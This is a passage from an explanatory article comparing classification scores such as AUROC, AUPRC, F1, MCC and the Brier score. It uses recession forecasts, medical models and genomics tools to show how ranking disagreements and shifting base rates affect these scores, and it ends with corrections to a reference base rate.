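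Lahiri and colleagues offered another explanation, that the best forecasters do use the spread. Four quarters ahead, current and past values of the spread explained about 10% of the variation in the average forecast of the ten most accurate panel members, and only 1% for the panel as a whole. However, they picked the ten who turned out to be closest in each quarter separately. When GDP fell, this selected the people who had given high probabilities, and when it grew, the people who had given low ones. The average of the selected forecasts would follow the outcome even if everyone had been guessing, and so would tend to be correlated with anything that predicts the outcome, including the spread.

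Forecasters may also discount the spread because they look at other data. The Federal Reserve Board paper found that adding a credit spread, which measures how much more companies pay to borrow, greatly reduced false positives. Kiley (2023), in *Recession Signals and Business Cycle Dynamics*, found that methods centred on the yield curve overstate the risk of recession when they leave out other indicators. The overstatement was often small but large in 2022.

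The spread turned negative that October, almost a year after Lahiri and Yang's data end. Two years later, The Capital Spectator's *The Yield Curve’s “Infallible” Recession Signal Failed This Time* judged the warning almost certainly false. GDP was growing at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). Two years of inversion, at 22 days a month, would add 528 false alarms to the 604 that Lahiri and Yang counted at a threshold of zero. Recall would stay at 50%, because there was no new recession to detect, but precision would fall from 63% to 48%. False alarms would then outnumber correct warnings, so calling a recession whenever the yield curve inverts would be less accurate than always saying "no".

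## Why the scores rank the same forecasts differently

Suppose two forecasters each rank the same 20 months from most to least likely to be in recession, and two of those months turn out to be recession months. Forecaster A ranked them 1st and 12th, and forecaster B ranked them 4th and 5th. A does better on three of the five scores and B on the other two:

| Score | A (1st and 12th) | B (4th and 5th) | Better |
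|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/12)/2 = 0.58 | (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33 | A |
| Best F1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 4/7 = 0.57 | A |
| Best MCC | 0.69 | 0.58 | A |
| AUROC | 1 − 10/36 = 0.72 | 1 − 6/36 = 0.83 | B |
| Best balanced accuracy | (1/2 + 18/18)/2 = 0.75 | (2/2 + 15/18)/2 = 0.92 | B |

Average precision is the mean of the precision at the two recession months' ranks. AUROC compares each of the 2 recession months with each of the 18 other months, which makes 36 pairs. A ranked ten other months above the second recession month, so ten pairs are in the wrong order. B ranked three other months above both recession months, so six pairs are in the wrong order.

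F1, MCC and balanced accuracy need a threshold, and the table uses whichever threshold gives each forecaster the highest score. A does best by saying "yes" to the top month only, which catches one recession month without a false alarm. B does best by saying "yes" to the top five, which catches both recession months but raises three false alarms. B's calls are therefore better for anyone who considers a miss more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and worse for anyone who considers it less than three times as bad.

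B's three false alarms happen to fall between the numbers at which B would lose its lead on the different scores. If B had caught both recession months with nine false alarms, the two forecasters would have tied on balanced accuracy. With two false alarms, they would have tied on F1, and B would have been behind on MCC.

### Disagreement requires crossing curves

AUROC and AUPRC don't depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain why they disagree. A's ROC curve starts at a recall of 50% and reaches 100% at a false positive rate of 10/18, or 56%. B's recall is zero until the false positive rate reaches 3/18, or 17%, and then jumps to 100%. A's curve is therefore higher below 17%, B's is higher between 17% and 56%, and the two coincide after that.

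Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed number of events and non-events, one forecaster's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two forecasters differently only if their curves cross.

The proof compares the two forecasters at the same recall, where they have the same number of true positives. If the first forecaster's ROC curve dominates, the first forecaster has no more false positives than the second at that recall. Precision is TP/(TP+FP), so the first forecaster's precision is at least as high. This holds at every recall, so its precision-recall curve also dominates. The same steps in reverse prove the converse. A forecaster whose curve dominates therefore has an AUROC and an AUPRC at least as high as the other's.

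The argument extends to the other three scores because, at a given recall, fewer false alarms also mean a higher F1, balanced accuracy and MCC. If one forecaster's curve dominates, all five scores rank the forecasters the same way, provided that each forecaster uses their own best threshold. At a common threshold such as 50%, the rankings may differ, because a forecaster who ranks cases very well may never give a probability that high.

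When neither forecaster gives two cases the same score, we can check for dominance by counting the non-events each ranks above the first event, above the second, and so on. The counts are 0 and 10 for A, and 3 and 3 for B. If one forecaster had the lower or equal count at every position, the choice of metric wouldn't matter. A has the lower count at the first position and B at the second, so neither dominates.

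Curves can also cross when AUROC and average precision favor the same forecast. If A had ranked the second recession month 7th instead of 12th, the counts would be 0 and 5 and the curves would still cross, but A would have both the higher AUROC (0.86 to 0.83) and the higher average precision (0.64 to 0.33).

With more cases and rarer events, the disagreement can be much larger. Davis and Goadrich constructed two curves for 20 events and 2,000 non-events:

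| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The first curve belongs to a forecaster who ranked over half of the events very high and the rest poorly. A forecaster could get the second pair of values by spreading all 20 events evenly through the top 520 cases, which makes precision about 20/520, or 3.8%, at any recall. The second forecaster would be nearly useless to someone who can investigate only ten cases, but someone who had to find all 20 events might well prefer that forecaster.

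### Where in the ranking a mistake matters most

As the formulas from McDermott and colleagues given earlier imply, false positives near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC the most, while AUROC weights them all equally. Their second theorem applies this to the smallest possible improvement, which is to swap an event with the non-event directly above it. Each swap corrects exactly one pair, so it always raises AUROC by one divided by the number of pairs, wherever in the ranking it happens. For average precision, the gain depends on the position. If there are R events and the k-th of them moves from rank r to rank r − 1, average precision rises by

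$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\frac{k}{r-1}-\frac{k}{r}\right)=\frac{k}{R\,r\,(r-1)}$$

The 20 months give these gains:

| Recession months ranked | Improvement | Gain in AUROC | Gain in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 12th | 12th to 11th | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 4th and 5th | 4th to 3rd | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 2nd and 12th | 2nd to 1st | 0.028 | 0.250 |

Moving a recession month from 2nd to 1st raises average precision 33 times as much as moving one from 12th to 11th. This is why A is so far ahead on average precision. Of A's 0.58, 0.50 comes from the recession month it ranks first, and the ten false positives ranked above the other recession month lower the score relatively little.

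Under the theorem, correcting the higher of two mistakes always raises AUPRC more. For average precision in a small sample, this is a strong tendency with some exceptions. If the two recession months are ranked 10th and 12th, moving the first up one place adds 0.006 to average precision and moving the second up one place adds 0.008. The second move adds more despite the lower rank because k is 2 instead of 1. Exceptions can occur when events are close together behind a run of non-events.

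Zhou, Zhe and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result three years earlier in *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve*. They compared an old model with a new one by measuring, at each point in the ranking of events, how much the new model changed the share of non-events ranked below that point. The change in AUROC is the plain average of these differences, while the change in average precision is a weighted average that gives more weight to the highest-risk cases. The weights become more uneven as events become rarer.

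They began with a puzzling medical case. Two models predicted which survivors of childhood cancer would have acute ovarian failure. One used the radiation dose prescribed for each region of the body, and the other used a more expensive estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. Among 875 survivors, 50 had ovarian failure:

| | Prescribed dose | Ovarian dose |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
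| Average precision | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Brier skill score | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Women given a risk of 50% or more | 13 | 37 |
| Of these, women with ovarian failure | 6 | 30 |

At a threshold of 50%, the model with the expensive ovarian-dose estimate caught 30 cases of ovarian failure and the other model caught 6, with seven false alarms each. The ovarian-dose model still had the lower AUROC, so judging by AUROC alone, the estimate would not seem worth paying for. Its AUROC was lower because of the lowest-ranked tenth of the cases, about five women. Everywhere else, it separated women with ovarian failure from the others better than the other model did.

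Whether those five women should determine the choice of model depends on what doctors use it for. The ovarian-dose model is clearly better for choosing women for treatment that preserves fertility. But if doctors want to tell some women that they need no follow-up, the lowest-ranked cases are the ones that matter, because those are the women they would wrongly reassure.

### Four recession models and three scores

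Real recession forecasts show the same kind of disagreement. Billakanti and Shin tested whether it helps to simplify economic data before giving them to a model. They turned each of 122 monthly series on the US economy into a yes-or-no warning, which is "yes" when the series is unusually weak by its own past standards, and called this the "at-risk" transformation. They based the cut-off on how weak the series typically were in the recessions before 1990 and kept it fixed afterwards.

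They fed the warnings into a logistic regression, together with the same warnings from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. They compared this model with three that use the original numbers. The first is a logistic regression on all the series. The second condenses the series into eight principal components, combinations that capture much of the series' common movement. The third is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

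The models forecast whether the economy would be in recession 3, 6 or 12 months ahead. As in real forecasting, they never learned from later months. The first models used data from January 1960 to December 1989 and produced a forecast for January 1990. Billakanti and Shin then added one month of data, re-estimated everything, and repeated this until December 2024, which gave 420 forecasts at each horizon.

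| Model | AUPRC, 3 / 6 / 12 months | AUROC, 3 / 6 / 12 months | Brier score, 3 / 6 / 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk warnings | 0.718 / 0.370 / 0.398 | 0.949 / 0.861 / 0.826 | 0.049 / 0.082 / 0.087 |
| All series | 0.501 / 0.286 / 0.170 | 0.913 / 0.801 / 0.753 | 0.069 / 0.096 / 0.121 |
| Principal components | 0.552 / 0.408 / 0.314 | 0.923 / 0.895 / 0.843 | 0.064 / 0.083 / 0.108 |
| XGBoost | 0.584 / 0.338 / 0.351 | 0.920 / 0.829 / 0.822 | 0.062 / 0.085 / 0.098 |

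At a twelve-month horizon, the at-risk model scores higher than the principal-components model on AUPRC (0.398 to 0.314) but lower on AUROC (0.826 to 0.843), so their curves must cross. The principal-components model ranked about 235 more of the 13,824 positive-negative pairs correctly, while the at-risk model ranked cases better near the top. Of the four models, the principal-components model is first on AUROC but only third on AUPRC. With only four recessions in the sample, all these figures are very uncertain, and the order could easily have been different.

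At six months, AUROC and AUPRC rank all four models in the same order, with the principal components model first. At three months, both rank the at-risk model best and the plain logistic regression worst, and they differ only in the order of the two models in between.

Billakanti and Shin chose AUPRC as a main score because it puts more weight on false alarms. They also object that a model can have a high AUROC by doing well in long expansions and poorly in short recessions. That objection is weak because every pair that AUROC compares contains a recession month, so a model can't get a high AUROC without ranking most recession months above most other months. A better argument for AUPRC here is that people may act only on the strongest warnings.

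The Brier score ranks the models in a third order. Six months ahead, the principal-components model has the best AUROC and AUPRC, but the at-risk model has a slightly lower Brier score, which also depends on whether the probabilities are calibrated. Three months ahead, the at-risk model beats XGBoost on the Brier score entirely because of recession months, when its mean squared error was 0.222 and XGBoost's was 0.513. In expansions, its error was 0.031, about twice XGBoost's 0.015.

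A good ranking doesn't guarantee useful probabilities. In another test, Billakanti and Shin turned ten well-known indicators into at-risk warnings. Twelve months ahead, the warnings had an AUPRC of 0.451, higher than any model in the table, but a Brier score of 0.117. XGBoost on the same ten indicators had a lower AUPRC, 0.343, but a better Brier score, 0.090.

For comparison, Billakanti and Shin note that a forecast of 50% every month has a Brier score of 0.25, which is very easy to beat when the event is rare. A forecast of 0% every month would have scored 36/420, or 0.086, slightly better than every model in the table at twelve months. The models did contain information, since an AUROC of 0.826 is far above 0.5, but their probabilities were too poorly calibrated for it to show in the Brier score.

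### The case for precision-recall plots

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better score when events are rare, and they often cite *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). Saito and Rehmsmeier found 33 genome studies that had sorted large, imbalanced datasets into two classes, of which 22 used ROC analysis and only four used precision-recall curves. They argued that relying on ROC analysis could mislead readers, and supported this with a simulation and a re-analysis of real data.

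In the simulation, they compared two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8. The first has good "early retrieval", meaning that its highest-scoring cases are mostly events. Its scores for events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its scores for non-events are mostly close to 0. The second has poor early retrieval. Its scores for non-events are spread evenly, and its scores for events are mostly close to 1. With 1,000 events and 10,000 non-events, the distributions they chose imply these averages:

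| Recall | False alarms, good early retrieval | Precision | False alarms, poor early retrieval | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 99% | 260 | 28% |
| 50% | 625 | 44% | 1,591 | 24% |
| 90% | 6,561 | 12% | 4,377 | 17% |

The first classifier is far better for finding a few near-certain events, and the second is better for finding nearly all events. Their curves cross at a recall of about 72%. Both have the same AUROC because the differences cancel out exactly, but AUPRC is about 0.51 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

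This shows that AUROC can hide a difference that matters, but which classifier is better depends on how many events the user needs to find. A partial AUROC can also separate the two, as AUPRC does. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that evaluators who care about the top of the ranking can use this score. They simulated a similar pair of classifiers, and the partial area up to a false positive rate of 10% distinguished them. For the pair in the table, the standardised partial areas are 0.71 and 0.57.

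Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-analysed five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, which are short molecules that help to regulate other genes. They used two test sets. The first had 819 real genes among 11,879 candidates (6.9%), and the second had 111 among 13,555 (0.8%):

| Program | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set | AUPRC, first set | AUPRC, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
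| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

AUROC and AUPRC rank different programs first on both sets. On the first set, MiRFinder leads in AUROC by only 0.001, which Saito and Rehmsmeier consider too small to matter. On the second set, RNAmicro is well ahead on AUROC, but MiRFinder has twice its AUPRC. Within each set, the other three programs come in the same order on both metrics, so only first and second place differ.

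MiRFinder is probably the better choice on the second set for a laboratory that has to test each candidate. At one threshold it finds about a quarter of the real genes with a precision of about 25%, so the laboratory would find 28 genes by testing roughly 110 candidates. RNAmicro's AUPRC is more than six times the base rate, so Saito and Rehmsmeier seem too harsh in describing all four of the other tools as close to random on this set.

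Saito and Rehmsmeier's strongest argument is about how people read the plots. With 1,000 non-events, the classifier with poor early retrieval finds half the events at a precision of about 76%. With 10,000 non-events, precision at the same point falls to 24%, but the ROC plot looks exactly the same. A reader who doesn't do the arithmetic may not notice how many of the warnings would be wrong, whereas a precision-recall plot makes this obvious. They therefore recommend the precision-recall plot as a visual tool, and point out that neither area, being a single number, can show how performance changes along the curve.

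### Two questions behind one claim

McDermott and colleagues dispute the broader claim that AUPRC is better for comparing models whenever events are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for this claim, by hand and with a language model, and found 424 that make it. Of these, 167 cite no source, 135 cite only papers that never made the claim, and 122 (29%) cite at least one paper that did.

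Davis and Goadrich are the most common mistaken source for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC, and 144 papers cite them for it. They argued that precision-recall *curves* are more informative when events are rare, and that ROC curves can look too optimistic. But they never recommended the *area* under the precision-recall curve over AUROC. The difference matters because a curve shows performance at different thresholds, while an area reduces all of them to one number for comparing models.

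*VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for finding rare cases, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier as having demonstrated that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC under strong imbalance. Their article uses the areas under the curves as supporting evidence, but its final recommendation is for the precision-recall plot. AUPRC may still suit *VAE-Inf*, but for a different reason than the one it gives. For credit card fraud, it labels only the highest-scoring 0.17% of transactions as fraud, so mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most.

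Citation counts show how the claim spread, but not whether it is true. The arguments for the claim mix the question of whether people will misunderstand a single high AUROC with the question of which of two forecasters a score ranks higher.

Critics of AUROC have good examples. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 17,018 hospital patients with COVID-19 would need dialysis. Of these patients, 9.5% did. The model's AUROC was 0.927, but its yes-or-no predictions had a recall of only 36% and a precision of 53%. A doctor who saw only the AUROC would expect much better predictions.

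Some of the low recall comes from the threshold. The reported figures imply that the model predicted "yes" for about 6.4% of patients, fewer than the 9.5% who needed the treatment. A lower threshold would have identified more of the patients who needed it but also produced more false alarms. Ventura and colleagues conclude that AUROC is not enough on its own and that researchers should also report precision and recall for the rare class. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't make AUPRC a better score for choosing between models.

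*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC when events are rare because the two measure different things, not because AUROC overestimates performance.

Davis and Goadrich suggested that ROC curves hide differences because, when non-events are numerous, many extra false positives change the false positive rate only slightly. Richardson and colleagues trace much of the later preference for AUPRC to this remark, and object that Davis and Goadrich supported it with no simulation or calculation. The rate does change little, since 38 extra false positives among 384 non-recession months add only ten percentage points. But we divide every forecaster's false positives by the same 384, which leaves their order unchanged and only makes the differences look small.

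*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks. On test sets with ten non-events for each event, AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods very differently. The study recommends AUPRC as the first choice, partly because it accounts for the imbalance. The different rankings show that the choice of metric matters, but they don't show which metric is right. Choosing a metric requires knowing how someone will use the predictions.

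McDermott and colleagues are therefore right that rarity alone doesn't justify AUPRC. The choice should depend on whether mistakes near the top of the ranking are worse than mistakes further down. They recommend AUPRC for some tasks where mistakes near the top are worse, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

However, the rule of thumb they criticise has some basis. When events are rare, users often can't act on more than a small share of the cases, so the top of the ranking often matters most. Recessions are a partial exception. In the yield spread data, the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy produced a warning on 34% of all days. Someone who dislikes missed recessions enough to use such a threshold cares about mistakes well below the top of the ranking, which have little weight in AUPRC.

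They also describe AUROC as impartial because it gives every correction to the ranking the same weight. Equal weighting is still a choice, and it means that moving a recession month from 400th to 399th place counts as much as moving it from 2nd to 1st.

### Groups with different base rates

McDermott and colleagues also object that when cases come from groups with different base rates, AUPRC tends to favor the high-rate group. Cases from a group in which the event is common tend to have higher scores, so they fill the top of the ranking. Correcting ranking errors there raises AUPRC most, so someone who picks models by AUPRC will tend to pick those that improve on that group.

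Their third theorem covers an extreme case of this. Suppose the probabilities are perfectly calibrated for one group, whose base rate falls towards zero while the other group's does not. The single swap that would raise AUPRC most then almost certainly involves two neighbouring cases from the other group.

A simulation of the effect used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an overall AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, each step made the single correction that raised the chosen score most. Choosing corrections by AUPRC improved performance much more in the 5% group than in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both at about the same rate.

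In a more realistic version, they generated 15 random reshufflings of the ranking at each step and kept the best one. Choosing by AUPRC made the ranking *within* the 1% group worse than it had been at the start. But each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one event. Repeating the simulations on 20 random datasets reduces the role of luck, but such small groups are still an unusual test.

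The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained XGBoost models on four public datasets covering income, repeat offending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. Where the groups' base rates were similar, the results were mixed. Where the rates differed more, a high AUPRC coincided with an advantage for the high-rate group more often than a high AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). These base-rate differences were all much smaller than the fivefold one in the simulation, and McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild.

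The same thing could happen in economic forecasting, where fairness between people isn't at issue. Suppose an evaluator pools recession forecasts for several countries, some of which are in recession three or four times as often as others. The highest probabilities will mostly belong to the recession-prone countries, and a model that improves only on those countries may have the highest AUPRC. A central bank in a more stable country would learn more from a score for its own country, if it has had enough recessions to compute one.

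## How each score changes when the base rate shifts

Different base rates also cause trouble when someone compares scores from separate samples. If a model's F1 is lower in a calm decade than in a turbulent one, the model may have become worse, or there may simply have been fewer recessions to find. To isolate the second effect, suppose a forecaster always catches 80% of events and raises false alarms on 10% of non-events, while the event becomes rarer:

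| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The forecaster distinguishes events from non-events equally well in every row. Baygin and colleagues used the same recall and false positive rate in one scenario and found the same falls in precision, F1 and MCC.

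### Deriving the values

With 10,000 cases and a base rate of 50%, the forecaster catches 4,000 of the 5,000 events and raises 500 false alarms. At 0.1%, the forecaster catches 8 of the 10 events, but the 9,990 non-events produce 999 false alarms. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. The effect is easier to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

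$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Recall divided by the false positive rate is 8 here, so a warning multiplies the odds of an event by 8 at every base rate. Even odds become 8 to 1, a precision of 0.89, and odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999, a precision of 0.008.

Dividing every count in the F1 formula by the number of cases gives

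$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR} + \pi}$$

At a base rate of 10%, F1 is 0.16/(0.08 + 0.09 + 0.10) = 0.59. MCC is J × √(π(1−π)/(q(1−q))), where π is the base rate and q is the share of "yes" calls. J is 0.7 in every row. At a base rate of 1%, q is 0.107, so MCC is 0.7 × √(0.0099/0.0956) = 0.23.

MCC falls more slowly than F1 because of the square root. Between base rates of 1% and 0.1%, F1 falls to about a ninth of its value and MCC to about a third. But MCC can still fall from 0.70 to 0.07 with no change in skill, so it is unsuitable for comparing samples with very different base rates.

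Balanced accuracy stays the same because it averages two rates, each calculated within one class. Accuracy rises slightly towards 90%, the share of non-events that the forecaster calls correctly, although always saying "no" would be at least as accurate in the last three rows.

F1 also falls for a forecaster without skill. Always saying "yes" gives an F1 of 0.667 at a base rate of 50% and 0.002 at 0.1%. The F1 of the forecaster in the table is 1.3 times the no-skill value at 50% and almost eight times that value at 0.1%. The forecaster therefore seems to get much worse when judged by F1 and much better when judged by this ratio, although its skill hasn't changed.

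### Why AUROC stays the same and AUPRC falls

In the earlier example of ten months, the two recession months ranked first and fourth. Suppose we added nine copies of each of the other eight months, with the same forecasts. The base rate would fall from 20% to 2.4%. AUROC would still be 0.875, because 20 of 160 pairs would be in the wrong order instead of two of 16. But 20 false alarms instead of two would rank above the second recession month, so precision at that month's rank would fall from 2/4 to 2/22, and average precision from 0.75 to 0.55.

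Richardson and colleagues tested this with three simulated forecasters of different skill. They drew the scores of non-events from a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of events from one centred on 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the forecaster. Each sample had 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 non-events for every event. They ran each simulation 1,000 times. Each forecaster's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while AUPRC fell sharply as events became rarer.

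They then compared two models on a real problem, predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. About 27% of the cases were positives. The advanced model had an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.74, and the simple one had 0.87 and 0.65. When they resampled the non-events to get equal numbers of both classes, AUROC stayed the same, so the imbalance was not hiding the advanced model's advantage on that metric. The gap was larger, at 0.07, on the partial AUROC up to a false positive rate of 10%, so the advanced model was mainly better near the top of the ranking.

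Saito and Rehmsmeier saw it as a weakness that the ROC plot doesn't change with the base rate. Richardson and colleagues consider this a strength, because it separates the forecaster's skill from the class mix of one dataset. Both have a point. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning next year needs the precision at next year's base rate. But checking whether a model has become worse since the 1980s requires a score that doesn't change just because recessions have become less common.

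### Comparing periods, horizons and datasets

This table shows how a recession forecaster with the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10% would score on some of the samples described earlier:

| What the forecaster predicts | Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession months, 1854–1919 | 45% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Recession months, 1945–2020 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
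| A recession starting within 12 months, 1990–2024 | 10.2% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| A recession starting within 3 months, 1990–2024 | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

F1 is twice as high for the twelve-month window as for the three-month window, although the forecaster is no better at twelve-month forecasts. The same problem affects comparisons between countries if one country has more recessions than another.

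The base rate can also change which of two forecasters scores higher. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for both F1 and AUPRC. For example, forecasters A and B from the previous section had best F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.57. A's score would be the same at any base rate, because A raised no false alarms. But if there were eight non-recession months instead of 18, and B raised false alarms at the same rate, B's score would be 0.75. So A has the higher F1 at a base rate of 10%, and B has the higher F1 at 20%. B leads on AUROC and balanced accuracy at both base rates.

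Brabec and colleagues point out that a researcher could exploit this by picking the base rate at which a favoured method outscores the others. They recommend plotting F1 or AUPRC against the base rate instead of reporting one value. Changing the base rate can reverse the ranking of two forecasters only if their ROC curves cross, and the same condition applies to disagreements between AUROC and AUPRC.

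In anomaly detection, where a system looks for faults or unusual readings, the base rate varies widely between standard test sets. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list ten, with anomalies making up between 0.19% and 90% of cases. The base rate can also vary within one test set, depending on whether images or pixels are counted. In MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels belong to one. The AUPRC for finding defective images therefore can't be compared with the AUPRC for finding defective pixels.

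Hermary and colleagues calculated four scores for every combination of recall and true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. When they changed the class mix from 50:50 to 5:95, AUPRC fell by at least 0.2 for most combinations and by up to 0.4 for some, while AUROC didn't change. The exact size of these drops depends on how they calculated AUPRC. In a balanced sample, they give an AUPRC of 0.75 to a system that never reports an anomaly. This matches the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 down to 0.5, whereas average precision would be 0.5.

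They also rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look more stable than it is, since a fall from 0.70 to 0.07 becomes a fall from 0.85 to 0.54. They put F1 at about 0.5 when 5% of cases are anomalies, recall is perfect and the true negative rate is 0.6, but the formula gives 0.21. An F1 of 0.5 would require a true negative rate of about 0.9.

### Artificially balanced test sets

Researchers sometimes discard most of the non-events from a test set to make the two classes equal in size. If our forecaster's developers did this, they could truthfully report a precision of 89%. In the 1990–2024 sample, where the base rate is 8.6%, the same forecaster would have a precision of 43%. At a base rate of 1%, 93% of its warnings would be wrong.

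Balancing also raises AUPRC, partly because it raises the lowest value that AUPRC can have. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derived this minimum. False positives can't outnumber the non-events, so precision at a given recall can't fall below

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + 1 - \pi}$$

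For example, with 100 events and 200 non-events, a forecaster with a recall of 60% has 60 true positives. A precision of 20% would then need 240 false positives, which is impossible. Averaging the lowest possible precision over all recalls gives

$$\text{AUPRC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

A forecaster who ranks every non-event above every event gets the lowest possible AUPRC. That minimum is 0.005 at a base rate of 1%, 0.044 at the base rate of recession months in 1990–2024, and 0.307 at a base rate of 50%. Discarding non-events until the base rate rises from 1% to 50% therefore adds 0.3 to the score of even this ranking.

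The minimum matters more if the evaluator looks only at high recall. At a base rate of 50%, the worst ranking still gets 47% of the available area between recalls of 0.8 and 1. The minimum also matters when scores are averaged over several tasks or subsamples, because those with the most events can dominate the average. In a film database that Boyd and colleagues examined, one task had a base rate near 50%, which gives a minimum of 0.31, while others had base rates near 5%.

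### Simple corrections to AUPRC

Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling AUPRC so that the worst ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Richardson and colleagues tried three other corrections, which were subtracting the base rate, dividing by it, and rescaling so that the base rate becomes 0. None of the three removed the effect of the base rate. The table applies all four to the best of their simulated forecasters, using the values that its two bell curves imply for a very large sample:

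| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| AUPRC minus the base rate | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by the base rate | 1.7 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Rescaled, with the base rate as 0 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Rescaled, with the worst ranking as 0 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC works tolerably well between base rates of 50% and 10% but fails at 1%. Dividing by the base rate reverses the direction of the error. Boyd and colleagues' rescaling hardly helps with rare events, because the minimum AUPRC it removes is then close to zero. They say only that it reduces the effect of the base rate.

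No single correction of this kind can work for every forecaster. Correcting an AUPRC requires the whole curve, because the size of the fall depends on where the false alarms are in the ranking. A forecaster who ranks every event above every non-event keeps an AUPRC of 1 at any base rate, while one who gives every case the same score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

### Recomputing scores at a reference base rate

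A better repair goes back to recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the class mix, and inserts a chosen base rate π₀ into the precision formula. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, write it in terms of the counts:

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{TP}{TP + c \times FP}, \qquad c = \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

The balanced test set above had 4,000 true positives and 500 false positives. To convert its precision to a base rate of 8.6%, we count each false positive as 10.7, which gives 4,000/(4,000 + 5,333) = 43%. Using the converted precision in the F1 formula gives F1 at the reference base rate, and converting precision at every point of the precision-recall curve gives AUPRC at that rate. For the forecaster in the last table, recomputing AUPRC at a 10% base rate would make all three values 0.48.

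The factor c applies to the number of false positives, not the false positive rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, applies the correction to F1 but uses c with the rate in one formula. As written, that formula would correct for the base rate twice, although the study's final expression is right.

The correction also changes how we read the yield spread results. With thresholds chosen to maximise $F_2$, the spread's precision rose with the length of the window, but so did the base rate. At a common base rate of 13.3%, the rise disappears:

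| A recession starts within | Precision as measured | Precision at a base rate of 13.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 42% |
| 12 months | 36% | 36% |
| 18 months | 48% | 36% |

This shows that longer windows had higher precision only because they contained more positive days. It doesn't prove that the spread is best at six months, because its recall was only 76% there, compared with 92% at twelve months.

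Several tests support the formula. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used the results for 5,000 events and 5,000 non-events to predict the curve for a sample with a tenth as many events, and the prediction closely matched the actual curve. Siblini and colleagues tested the formula on credit card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. For several reference base rates, they compared the formula's result with the average over 1,000 samples made by randomly discarding non-events. The two were very close, and the formula needed no repeated sampling.

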